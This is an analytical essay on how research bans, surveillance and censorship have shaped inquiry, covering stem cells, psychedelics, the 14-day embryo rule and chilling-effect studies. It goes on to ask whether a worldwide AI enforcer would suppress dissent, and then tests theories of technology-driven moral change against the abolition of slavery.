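Charities and private donors paid for most of the early revival of psychedelic research, and a few companies followed. In August 2024 the FDA refused the first of the companies' applications, which was for MDMA to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. BioSpace's *Psychedelics Space at a 'Tipping Point'* reports that the agency objected mainly to the design of the trials. A strong psychedelic is hard to test fairly because most patients can tell whether they have taken it.

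Psilocybin has gone further, with two late-stage trials by the British company Compass Pathways in people whose depression had not improved after at least two antidepressants. According to BioSpace's *Compass' Psychedelic Shows Durability 'In Spades' as Path to FDA Clears*, one dose lowered scores on a standard depression scale by 3.6 points at six weeks. In the other trial, two full doses lowered scores by 3.8 points more than two very small doses did. The scale runs from 0 to 60, so the average benefit is modest, although 39 per cent of the patients in the two-dose trial improved by a clinically meaningful amount by week six. Analysts noted a few cases of suicidal thoughts at the full dose.

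Compass Pathways completed its FDA application late in 2026, with data from more than 1,000 patients. Usona, an American non-profit, had reportedly filed one for a broader group of patients shortly before. BioSpace's *Compass to submit psilocybin depression drug for approval imminently after stock wobbles* notes that Usona has never disclosed its late-stage results. After an executive order in April 2026, both had received vouchers for a review of one or two months. Officials have reportedly shelved the voucher scheme, and a standard review takes 10 to 12 months. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* explains that even after approval, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the states would have to move the product out of Schedule I before anyone could sell it. Australia has let authorised psychiatrists give psychedelic therapy since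 2023, and its government has since agreed to fund treatment for some veterans, as The Microdose's *Could psilocybin be the first FDA-approved psychedelic?* reports.

Researchers could still gather the evidence needed to reconsider the restrictions on psychedelic drugs, but it took them about half a century. They relied on licences that stayed legally available, donors who did not need a profit, and regulators willing to judge each drug on its trial results.

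### Embryos: a limit that cost little until science reached it

The 14-day rule for embryo research goes back to a 1979 American government report and a 1984 British one, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. At about 14 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the line from head to tail. Until about then an embryo can split into twins, so some people hold that it is not yet an individual. Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the British inquiry, also wanted a limit that was easy to check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". Britain put the rule into law in 1990. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, almost every country that specifically permits embryo research has a version of it.

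For 25 years the 14-day rule stopped almost nothing, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 one team in the United States and another in Britain grew embryos for nearly two weeks, then ended the experiments to respect the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, told Parliament in June 2026 that laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because of the law rather than technical limits. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* notes that monkey embryos have survived in culture for up to 21 days. Human embryos probably could too.

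The rule mainly limits what scientists can learn about the third and fourth weeks of development, when the first organs begin to form. Embryologists call this period a black box. Later stages are easier to study because some women who end a pregnancy donate the tissue. Animals are an imperfect guide because human embryos grow at least one early tissue that nobody could have predicted from mice.

The rule may also have slowed research before 2016. Sarah Norcross, who directs a charity that supports extending the limit, says it discourages projects that even approach 14 days by making permission and funding harder to get. Scientists also had less reason to invent ways of keeping embryos alive for three weeks if they could never use them. Nobody can say how much sooner the 2016 experiments would have happened without the rule.

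But the 14-day rule probably made a good deal of research possible. In *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, Devaney (2025) argues that it has lasted more than three decades while allowing valuable work. The clear limit gave British legislators a compromise they could defend, and scientists could get a licence for any research within it. During the same years, embryologists in the United States, where the ethics board had lapsed, got no federal money.

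Since 2016, opinion has moved towards allowing research on embryos beyond 14 days. In 2021 the ISSCR withdrew its support for a fixed 14-day limit. *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public* explains that the ISSCR's guidelines now accept longer culture if local law permits it, the public supports it and a specialised committee approves. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023. Britain's fertility regulator recommended the same limit in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, and in 2025 the Nuffield Council began a review that included public discussions. France may also reconsider its rules when it next revises its bioethics law (Willows, 2026, *Embryo research and stem cells in France*). The British 14-day limit was still in force in June 2026, ten years after it began to affect research.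 *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* reports that some scholars want to keep the limit until society agrees on a replacement, because they see value in having a rule that people of different beliefs accept.

Some of the evidence in that debate came from research the rule did not cover. In 2021 British researchers analysed rare embryonic material from a pregnancy ended 16 to 19 days after fertilisation. They found that nerve cells had not yet begun to form, which bears on the worry that an older embryo might feel something. Biologists have also built models of embryos from stem cells, without egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team in Israel published one that resembled an embryo of about 14 days. Such models are useful only as far as they resemble real embryos, but a closer resemblance also makes it harder to explain why the rule should not apply to them.

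### What a single worldwide enforcer would leave open

The three restrictions left researchers different outlets.

| | Stem cells in the US, 2001–2009 | Psychedelics | Embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Federal money for new cell lines | Possession, production and use | Growth beyond day 14 |
| Exemptions | State and private money; older lines | Licensed research, at high cost | None in British law; anything up to day 14 with a licence |
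| Foreign research | Legal in several leading countries | Restricted nearly everywhere, more loosely in some places | Similar limit in almost every country that allows the research |
| Substitutes | Animal and adult cells, later reprogrammed cells | Few for studying the drugs' own effects | Animal embryos, donated tissue, embryo models |

American stem cell research had the most ways to continue under restrictions and recovered within about six years, while psychedelic research, which had a legal exemption that few could afford, took decades to recover. The comparison is loose because the fields also differed in prestige. In 2001, stem cells were among the most exciting subjects in biology, and top universities competed to work on them.

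A guardian AI with worldwide authority would stop stem cell researchers from getting around restrictions by working with colleagues abroad, which was their quickest option in the past. The 14-day rule already has a similar effect without any world authority. This shared norm has kept scientists from publishing a human embryo culture that runs well past the limit, so no country can show the others what they would gain or lose by allowing one. Private money would not help either, because the AI would stop the work whoever paid for it. Harvard's donors could replace federal grants because the research itself was legal.

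Perfect enforcement would also stop illegal use, which has been a source of medical ideas. People with cluster headaches, which are extremely painful, reported that LSD and magic mushrooms helped them, and researchers became interested partly because of these reports. Such reports are weak evidence, and illegal use harms people, but perfect enforcement would have prevented patients from making the discovery.

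Licensed exemptions could survive, and might even become cheaper. Much of the expense of studying psilocybin came from precautions against theft, such as weighing the drug every day. An AI that tracked every gram would make those precautions unnecessary. But its designers would have to want the research to happen and judge an exemption by how many scientists used it.

Substitutes would be the least dependable way for research to continue under a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe. Opponents of embryonic stem cell research objected to the destruction of embryos, so a cell with the same abilities, made without destroying an embryo, answered their objection. But if people ban a technology because of what it can do, a substitute that does the same thing is equally dangerous, and a guardian AI would have reason to ban it too.

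## How surveillance and secrecy affect inquiry and dissent

To stop a line of research everywhere, regardless of who funds it, an enforcer first has to find out who is doing it. Inspectors can guard rare materials or special machines if the work requires them, but if it requires only an idea and ordinary equipment, the enforcer has to watch people.

### What an enforcer would have to watch

Bostrom calls the extreme case the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison whose guards could see every inmate from a central tower. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and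 names until an investigation needs them. Bostrom estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom uses the scene to show what it might take to stop a weapon that is very easy to make, without judging whether doing so would be worthwhile. For biology, he also lists narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having scientists order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of owning the machines that make it.

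The MIRI draft takes a similarly narrow approach to computing hardware. Governments would locate existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure a site's electricity use. They could also require slow cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, this would let the owner run an existing model but not train a new one. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites this way, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

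Advanced chips are fairly easy to monitor because they come from a few factories, cost a lot and use a great deal of power. An inspector can count them without reading anyone's private messages. Ideas are harder to monitor because two people can share one in conversation and leave no trace. To confirm that nobody is working on an idea, an inspector has to ask people what they are doing or read what they write.

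The draft's checks on research therefore focus more on individual people. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who once worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields, monitor where the former specialists work, and place auditors inside some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. They accept that a project with a few researchers and common hardware would be hard to detect.

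These checks would also protect some people's privacy. If algorithms kept improving, people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers, and an enforcer would have to watch those computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. They would rather watch thousands of specialists than everybody's computer, which makes sense as long as the necessary skills stay rare.

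They also expect researchers to do much of the enforcement. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a strong social norm against the banned work would keep them away from it. But it is hard to discourage that work without also discouraging related lawful work.

### How a chilling effect works

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or research because they fear that someone is watching or might punish them. Once people learn that someone may be watching, they estimate what they could lose, such as a job, a friendship or their liberty. If the expected loss is too great, they say nothing or choose a safer subject. As more people do this, the remaining dissenters hear fewer people who agree with them, and they conform too.

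Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model this decision. Each person would like to express a certain level of dissent, from 0 to 1, and has a degree of boldness, meaning how much they value expressing it. The authority tolerates dissent up to some level and punishes whatever it observes above that. If the punishment is the same for every offence, a person speaks out when

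boldness × (desired dissent − tolerated dissent) > chance of detection × punishment

Suppose someone with a boldness of 2 wants to dissent at a level of 0.6, and the authority tolerates dissent up to 0.2. Speaking out is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to them. If the punishment is 1, they will speak as long as the chance of detection is below 80 per cent. Better surveillance can silence them by raising that chance, even if the law and the penalty stay the same.

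In Daymude and colleagues' model, an authority that detects all dissent, tolerates none and threatens a severe enough penalty silences everyone without having to punish anyone. A lack of prosecutions therefore doesn't show that people feel free to dissent. A moderate authority may never silence everyone, because punishing a defiant population takes a lot of resources. In one simulation of 100,000 people, the authority first relaxed its rules until it allowed all dissent, then tightened them gradually, and people reduced their dissent a little at a time. The outcome depends heavily on how much punishment people are willing to withstand early on. Early defiance would probably protect dissent less under a guardian AI, which could watch and punish people using very few resources.

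### What happened after the 2013 disclosures

American courts have long been sceptical of chilling effects. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint about army surveillance because the plaintiffs could not point to a specific harm, and in 2013 it called similar fears too speculative. A few months later Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet data the agency was collecting. The sudden change in public awareness gave researchers a way to measure chilling effects.

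Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects from a government list of terrorism-related keywords, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. He fitted one trend to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, up to August 2014. Views dropped immediately by about 30 per cent, or by just under 25 per cent without the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. The trend also reversed, from a rise of 41,000 views a month to a decline of 26,000 a month.

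The true effect was probably smaller. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent at the same time, so Penney suggests that the disclosures may account for as little as 10 points of the drop. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that his article counts left out mobile views, even though readers were gradually moving to phones. His total for the whole of Wikipedia covered every platform, so it could keep rising while desktop views of ordinary articles declined. The long-term trend is therefore especially doubtful.

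Penney also compared the terrorism articles with 25 articles about security agencies, which he thought people would not be afraid to read, and found no reliable drop in views of the security articles. When he excluded two of them that had months with extreme view counts, his simplest estimate showed a drop of about a fifth for the rest. That drop disappeared when he corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, while views of the terrorism articles still fell by about a quarter. The comparison supports a chilling effect, but that support depends on the statistical method.

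An article in Strategic Study India (2016) suggests a simpler explanation, that months of news about the NSA may just have distracted readers from terrorism.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) used Google search data from eleven countries and asked people to rate how sensitive each search term was. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government, by about 5 per cent according to Penney. Comparing sensitive terms with harmless ones guards against mistaking a general decline in searching for an effect of surveillance. But the result changed between drafts. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, says an earlier version found the change only in the United States, and calls press reports of it a wild exaggeration. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect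 Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, searches returned to normal after a few months.

Many people may never have noticed or cared. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Wittes (2014) published a note in which Tucker gave lack of interest as one reason to expect no change at all. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of his 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so most people would probably have kept reading. A small average effect could still include a large effect on a few people, and we can't tell from page views who stopped reading.

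An experiment avoids the problems of before-and-after comparisons. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded randomly chosen participants that the NSA monitors online activity, then asked everyone whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made many of those who received it less willing to comment when they believed most people disagreed with them. The study was small and measured what people said they would do, but it suggests that surveillance mainly discourages unpopular opinions.

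That fits the argument of Penney's 2025 book, *Chilling Effects: Repression, Conformity, and Power in the Digital Age*. He now puts less weight on fear of the law and more on conformity, arguing that people who are unsure what is safe follow what they take to be the social norm. If he is right, counting only the people who go silent understates the damage, because others keep talking but say what everyone else says. Bostrom similarly worries that people who think everything is on record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional".

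### Surveillance that people could not ignore

The effects are easier to find where surveillance was intense. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 190,000 informers in its last years, more than one for every hundred people. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders between Stasi districts, because some district offices recruited more informers than others. After German reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and institutions less, earned less and were more often unemployed. An earlier version of the paper also found fewer patents per person.

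These results suggest that surveillance does damage long after it ends, although they don't measure dissent or research directly. The Stasi also imprisoned people and ruined careers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of surveillance from that of punishment. Even the Stasi kept files on only a little over a third of the population, according to *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017).

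Surveillance aimed at a few scientists can frighten many others. From 2018 to 2022, the American Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, which looked for economic espionage and led to investigations of university researchers. Several of these cases collapsed. For *Caught in the crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and fear does not always change what people do.

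In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) examined the publication records of over 113,000 American scientists. After NIH began investigating foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Some of this relative decline may reflect lost partnerships rather than fear. But working with Chinese colleagues was legal, and most of these scientists had done nothing wrong. The MIRI draft's interviews with people in neighbouring fields could have a similar effect on machine-learning researchers whose work is permitted.

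### Controls on knowledge itself

Governments also restrict knowledge directly, through security rules, secrecy orders and censorship. The mildest are rules about who may handle dangerous materials. After someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001, Congress required American laboratories that held certain pathogens to register, keep strict inventories and submit their staff to security checks.

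*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) examined papers on anthrax and Ebola. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, helped by a sharp rise in government funding. But researchers left the field sooner than those who studied an unrestricted bacterium, and each paper cost two to five times as much research money as before. The rules probably did not cause the whole increase, because a sudden rise in funding often produces fewer results per dollar. A field can evidently survive strict controls on materials if the government is willing to pay, but under a permanent limit the government would have to keep paying after the original fear had faded.

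Secrecy does more harm to the people it excludes. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered the inventors named in about 11,000 applications to keep their inventions secret. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Daniel Gross (2023) found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also slowed its commercial use and made it harder for others to build on. Companies shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, even though officials lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Patents are an incomplete record of invention, since a company can keep inventing without applying for them.

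Scher and colleagues cite the peacetime successor to that programme, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, as a precedent for their research controls, and note that officials have used it on hundreds of patents related to cryptography. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, shows how secrecy can hold back inquiry. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked it out in the early 1970s, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Outsiders could build on the idea only because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published it in 1976.

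Another precedent in the draft is the American "born secret" rule of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Under such a rule, researchers have good reason to avoid the subject, because they may not know whether they can legally share a result until they have it.

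Catholic censorship in Italy shows what can happen when people avoid subjects for generations. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix (2023) studied members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750 and identified those whose books the Church had banned. Judging by their publications, the banned authors were at first better scholars than the others. That gap narrowed over time, and the Church banned fewer authors.

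Blasutto and de la Croix model two ways censorship reduced scholarship in Italy. It made forbidden books harder to find, so later scholars learned less from them, and it led talented people to choose permitted subjects. They estimate that censorship reduced their measure of publications per scholar by about 30 per cent, and that half of this loss came from scholars choosing safer subjects. These estimates depend on the model, and Italy was also losing wealth and trade to northern Europe in the same period.

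A fall in the number of bans may mean that fewer people are writing anything censors would ban, rather than that censorship has become milder. A later generation reviewing a permanent limit on technology could likewise misjudge it as mild if it counted only violations and rejected applications. Italian scholars who were censored at home could still publish abroad. Galileo's last great book came out in the Dutch city of Leiden in 1638, after the Inquisition had forbidden him to publish. Worldwide enforcement of a limit would remove that option.

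### Whether an AI monitor would chill less

Most of this evidence concerns human watchers, who gossip, hold grudges and want promotions. A guardian AI might examine everything but disclose only violations. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1983 when it let police dogs sniff luggage without a warrant, because a sniff reveals only whether the luggage contains drugs. With a monitor like that, people could read about anthrax or criticise the ban without anyone finding out.

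*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast, 2021) reports that people accept tracking more readily when only a machine does it, because they expect less judgement. But *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek, 2024) found that people who believed an AI was assessing them felt less free than those with a human assessor, and in one experiment they produced fewer ideas. The difference shrank when the researchers said the AI was there to help people improve. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people care what a monitor is for, though neither involved anything like a threat of prison.

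A monitor that disclosed only violations would also have to recognise them accurately. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. In a world of 8 billion people, that is at least 8,000. If the AI caught all 8,000 and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would also report about 800,000 innocent people, or 99 per cent of everyone it flagged. Chemists, novelists researching a plot and critics of the ban would be wrongly flagged more often than other people because they would behave more like violators, so they would have the most reason to be careful.

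People would also have to believe that the AI would keep its recordings private. Few Wikipedia readers in 2013 can have expected an NSA officer to read their browsing history, yet some of them probably stopped reading certain articles. A promise about today's rules would not be enough if the AI stored its recordings, because a later government could change what counted as a violation. The MIRI draft lets its technical body revise the definition of restricted research, which is sensible as technology changes but leaves scientists unsure which research will be allowed in ten years.

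An AI monitor could discourage inquiry and dissent less than human watchers would if it enforced a short public list of offences, promptly deleted its records of everything else and rarely made mistakes. Outsiders would have to be able to check that it met these conditions. They are much easier to meet for a limit on chips or uranium than for a limit on research, where the monitor has to judge what people mean.

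### Why early moral dissent is especially exposed

Bostrom's case for surveillance supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. This limit is meant to allow the prevention of mass murder without interfering in ordinary politics, but a new moral view may also offend nearly everyone at first. Around 1785, when England still hanged men for having sex with each other, Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish them. He never published it because he feared the public's reaction, and the full text appeared only in 1978. He could still write it in private, which would have been impossible if he had worn the "freedom tag" Bostrom imagines, a device that continuously uploads video and audio for monitoring.

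*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that people need room to form beliefs "away from the unwanted gaze or interference of others". An early dissenter usually starts with a half-formed argument and needs a few trusted people to criticise it. The founders of the Mattachine Society, an early American gay rights group, met secretly in Los Angeles in 1950, and many members used false names. Sex between men was then a crime in every state, and a member who was exposed could lose his job. The FBI soon had informers in the society. It survived, so surveillance does not always destroy a movement, though those informers saw only part of what went on.

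Small groups are also fragile because each new dissenter often waits for others to go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a group of 100 people who all privately object to a practice, one might speak out regardless, another once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. If surveillance makes the second person wait for two others instead of one, the first speaks alone and nobody follows. An observer would conclude that the other 99 were content. Real groups are less orderly, but a chilling effect too small to show up in average page views could still stop a movement at this stage. A campaign that already has thousands of supporters, as British abolitionists did by the late 1780s, can lose a few without collapsing.

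Surveillance could also protect dissenters. Mobs have attacked many unpopular minorities while the police did nothing, and an AI that reliably reported violence would make such attacks much riskier for the attackers. Bostrom also expects less crime to create more trust, which could encourage people to try new ways of living. To provide this protection, the AI would have to report violence against people whom the majority despises, and ignore what those people say and how they live.

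People who want to loosen the limit would be the most exposed. To argue that a banned technology is safer than its opponents believe, they would have to study how it works, look for weaknesses in the official reasoning and discuss both with others. This would look much like the start of a violation to a monitor searching for forbidden research.

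## Theories of how technology changes morals, tested on the abolition of slavery

Surveillance can stop a moral movement by frightening its first members, but a permanent limit on technology might also stop one if people change their morals partly because they acquire new tools. Some philosophers have described how tools could change morals, while others attribute moral change mostly to argument, institutions and protest. The abolition of slavery is a good case for comparing these explanations because historians have studied it closely and Britain's campaign took place during the Industrial Revolution.

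### Six ways technology can change morals

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six mechanisms:

- Technology adds options. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body working after the brain had stopped, which could save organs for transplant. People had to decide whether this was right, and they came to define death in a new way, as brain death.
- It changes what a choice costs. A girl in a strict religious community could once break its rules among friends at little risk, but now somebody may film her on a phone. Contraception worked the other way, by making sex outside marriage less risky.
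- It makes new relationships possible. A gay teenager in a conservative village can move to a city with a large gay community.
- It changes what people in a relationship expect of each other. Email and smartphones led employers to expect replies in the evening, and some countries have passed laws against this.
- It shifts power. Once American car buyers could compare prices online and hang up on a pushy salesman, dealers began to bargain more honestly.
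- It changes what people perceive. Ultrasound pictures let expectant parents see a fetus as a separate being and a possible patient.

The same technology can have opposing effects. Cameras help governments watch citizens, but they also help citizens record police brutality. Danaher and Sætra accept that such effects are hard to predict. They describe only changes in what people believe and do, and take no position on whether moral truth ever changes. Their mechanisms therefore cannot show whether a particular moral change was progress.

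*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to their taxonomy, adds that a technology's moral effect depends on the concepts people use to understand it. For example, ventilators made it unclear when a patient had died, but people had to come up with the idea of brain death themselves.

### Pistols and ploughs

Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, examine technology's role in much larger moral shifts, such as the end of duelling in Britain. Gentlemen had mostly fought with swords, which required training that few people outside the aristocracy had. During the eighteenth century they switched to pistols, which took less skill, and businessmen and tradesmen began to fight duels too. Duelling then lost its value as a mark of rank, and by the middle of the nineteenth century it seemed vulgar or comical.

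The explanation is plausible but disputed. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge that Robert Shoemaker, the historian whose research they draw on, rejects part of it because the great majority of duellists were still gentlemen. He thinks ideas of honour became gentler, and that men could increasingly defend their reputations in court or in the newspapers.

Hopster and colleagues' oldest case is the plough. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than digging with a hoe and is harder to combine with childcare, so men did most of it. Economists have found that in societies whose ancestors used ploughs, fewer women today work outside the home, own companies or sit in parliament. The effect is small but remains after controlling for income, religion and many other factors. Hopster and colleagues say the plough created a "moral niche", a setting in which unequal rules about men and women were more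 likely to last. They can't tell whether it also caused a moral revolution, because nobody knows what the rules were before the plough.

Both cases involved old inventions. Pistols were more than two centuries old when they replaced swords in duels, and ploughs are thousands of years old. If people can change their morals by putting an old tool to a new use, some moral change could continue under a limit on new technology.

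These studies can't show how much moral change would be lost without invention. Hopster and colleagues, who reject the view that technology determines a society's morals, deliberately chose cases where it seemed to matter. Estimating technology's share of moral change would also require cases where morals changed while technology stayed much the same.

### Whether energy selects values

The classicist Ian Morris goes further in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. He argues that only some kinds of society can succeed with a given way of capturing energy, and that each kind rewards particular values. Foragers captured 4,000 to 8,000 kilocalories per person a day, according to a review quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. They could accumulate little wealth and had to cooperate, so they tended to treat each other as equals, though Morris thinks at least a tenth of adults died violently.

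In Ian Morris's account, farming favoured hierarchy. Communities whose values suited farming were more likely to survive, so nearly all farming societies would end up with those values (Pitetti 2017, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*). Fossil fuels then favoured equality again. Tolerance of violence falls at each stage, while tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and later declines (Ranalli 2016, *Fueling Value Change*).

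Morris printed four replies in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that Morris treats competition and efficiency as the forces behind all cultural change, which makes the outlook of modern capitalism seem natural. Seaford called Morris's account "closer to the ideas of our ruling class" than to the thought the age needs. Pitetti reports that Morris dismissed the charge. The historian Jonathan Spence doubted how well anyone can measure the values of past societies, and the novelist Margaret Atwood asked what people would value if civilization collapsed.

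The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from the values they ought to hold. Morris's theory covers only the values people hold, and she doubted that those values could serve their purpose if everybody believed his explanation of them. People who oppose slavery think it is wrong, and would find it odd to hear that their view merely suits a coal-burning economy. Morris's theory allows for moral change but not moral progress, because a society's morals can come to fit its fuel supply better without being any closer to the truth.

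The first laws against slavery are hard to reconcile with this theory, because they came in places that lived mainly by farming. Vermont banned adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, and Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780. In 1792 Denmark decided to end its slave trade. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, revolted in 1791 and forced French officials to recognise their freedom two years later. Fossil fuels did not rule out forced labour either. In 1944 Germany, one of the most industrialised countries in the world, had more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of whom were there against their will.

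Morris could answer that he describes averages over long periods, so a few exceptions don't matter. That answer protects the theory but makes it much less useful for predicting what people would believe after fifty or a hundred years under a permanent limit.

### Argument, security and protest

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell give institutions and reasoning a larger part. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they count as progress many shifts towards inclusive morality, which gives full moral standing to people outside one's own group. They argue that humans evolved to respond flexibly to outsiders. People who grow up with signs of danger, such as infectious disease, violence or fierce competition for resources, tend to distrust outsiders. Where life is safer and institutions let groups cooperate peacefully, people can be more generous, and reasoning can then lead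 them to extend their moral rules to others.

New technology matters in this account mainly because it can make life safer. A society with fixed technology could therefore keep the conditions for inclusive morality, as long as it stayed secure and well governed. England does not seem to have been very secure when the mass campaign for abolition began in the 1780s, since life expectancy at birth was still below 40. The account also allows for moral decline, because politicians can make people feel threatened when they are not.

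The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) doubts that argument achieves much by itself. In her study of American abolitionism, she finds that appeals to the Golden Rule largely failed because slaveholders and others who benefited from the racial hierarchy could always find a reason why the rule did not apply. She thinks power biases moral judgement in this way, and that correcting the bias takes practical methods as well as better reasoning.

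The most important method is what Anderson (2013) calls contention, in which people use debate and action to challenge the principles that govern how they treat one another. When a slave ran away, sued for freedom or joined a revolt, slaveholders found it harder to maintain that slaves accepted their position. Anderson uses contention to explain how people could recognise moral progress without assuming that today's views are right. A change is more likely to be progress if the people harmed by the old practice took part in making the change, because their involvement helps to correct the bias of the powerful.

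People also had to find out what freedom meant. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) uses Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as test cases, since all three tried new ways of organising work after slavery. Jamaica's apprenticeship system made former slaves keep working unpaid for their old masters for most of the week. Many refused to cooperate, British campaigners took up their cause, and apprenticeship ended in 1838, two years early. Many freed people then left the plantations to farm their own plots. They had learned something about what counted as free labour by trying out rules and resisting the bad ones, and they needed land and bargaining power much more than new machines.

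But resistance alone was not enough to end slavery, since slaves had rebelled and escaped for thousands of years before abolition. Anderson's account also has trouble explaining concern for victims who cannot speak for themselves. Hopster and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which nearly a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people. Yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s. Anderson could reply that this happened because animals can't resist.

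### Why Britain turned against slavery

In the 1790s British ships carried tens of thousands of Africans across the Atlantic every year. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to free about 800,000 slaves, mostly in the Caribbean.

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped pay for British industry, and that the industrialists then had no more use for slavery. In his account, the sugar colonies had been in decline since the American Revolution, and their protected market kept sugar expensive. If Williams was right, new technology was a major cause of abolition, because it created the industries whose owners turned against the planters.

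Seymour Drescher challenged Williams in *Econocide* (1977). He used trade records to show that the West Indies had a larger share of British trade around 1807 than before the American Revolution. Britain had also just conquered fertile land in Trinidad and Guiana, where planters wanted more slaves. The slave trade was therefore still valuable when Parliament ended it. David Beck Ryden later defended part of Williams's argument by pointing out that overproduction had made sugar very cheap in the years before the ban. A temporary glut could have weakened the planters in Parliament, but it does not show that slavery was in lasting decline.

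Britain also spent a great deal on stopping other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that the campaign cost an average of 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives. Over sixty years, the cost adds up to roughly one year's income. The estimate includes lost trade and higher sugar prices as well as naval patrols, so it depends on guesses about what would have happened without the campaign. Nobody in 1807 could have known the total cost, but the House of Commons still voted in 1850 to keep the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this persistence mainly to religious campaigners whose support governments needed in closely divided parliaments.

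The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that ideals were not enough to bring about abolition, which also had to seem useful to powerful people. His book *Moral Capital* (2006) traces the movement to the crisis of the American Revolution, when Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty and opposing the slave trade became a way to show virtue. In 1806 abolitionists won a partial ban by presenting it as a war measure that would stop British merchants from supplying slaves to the colonies of Britain's enemies.

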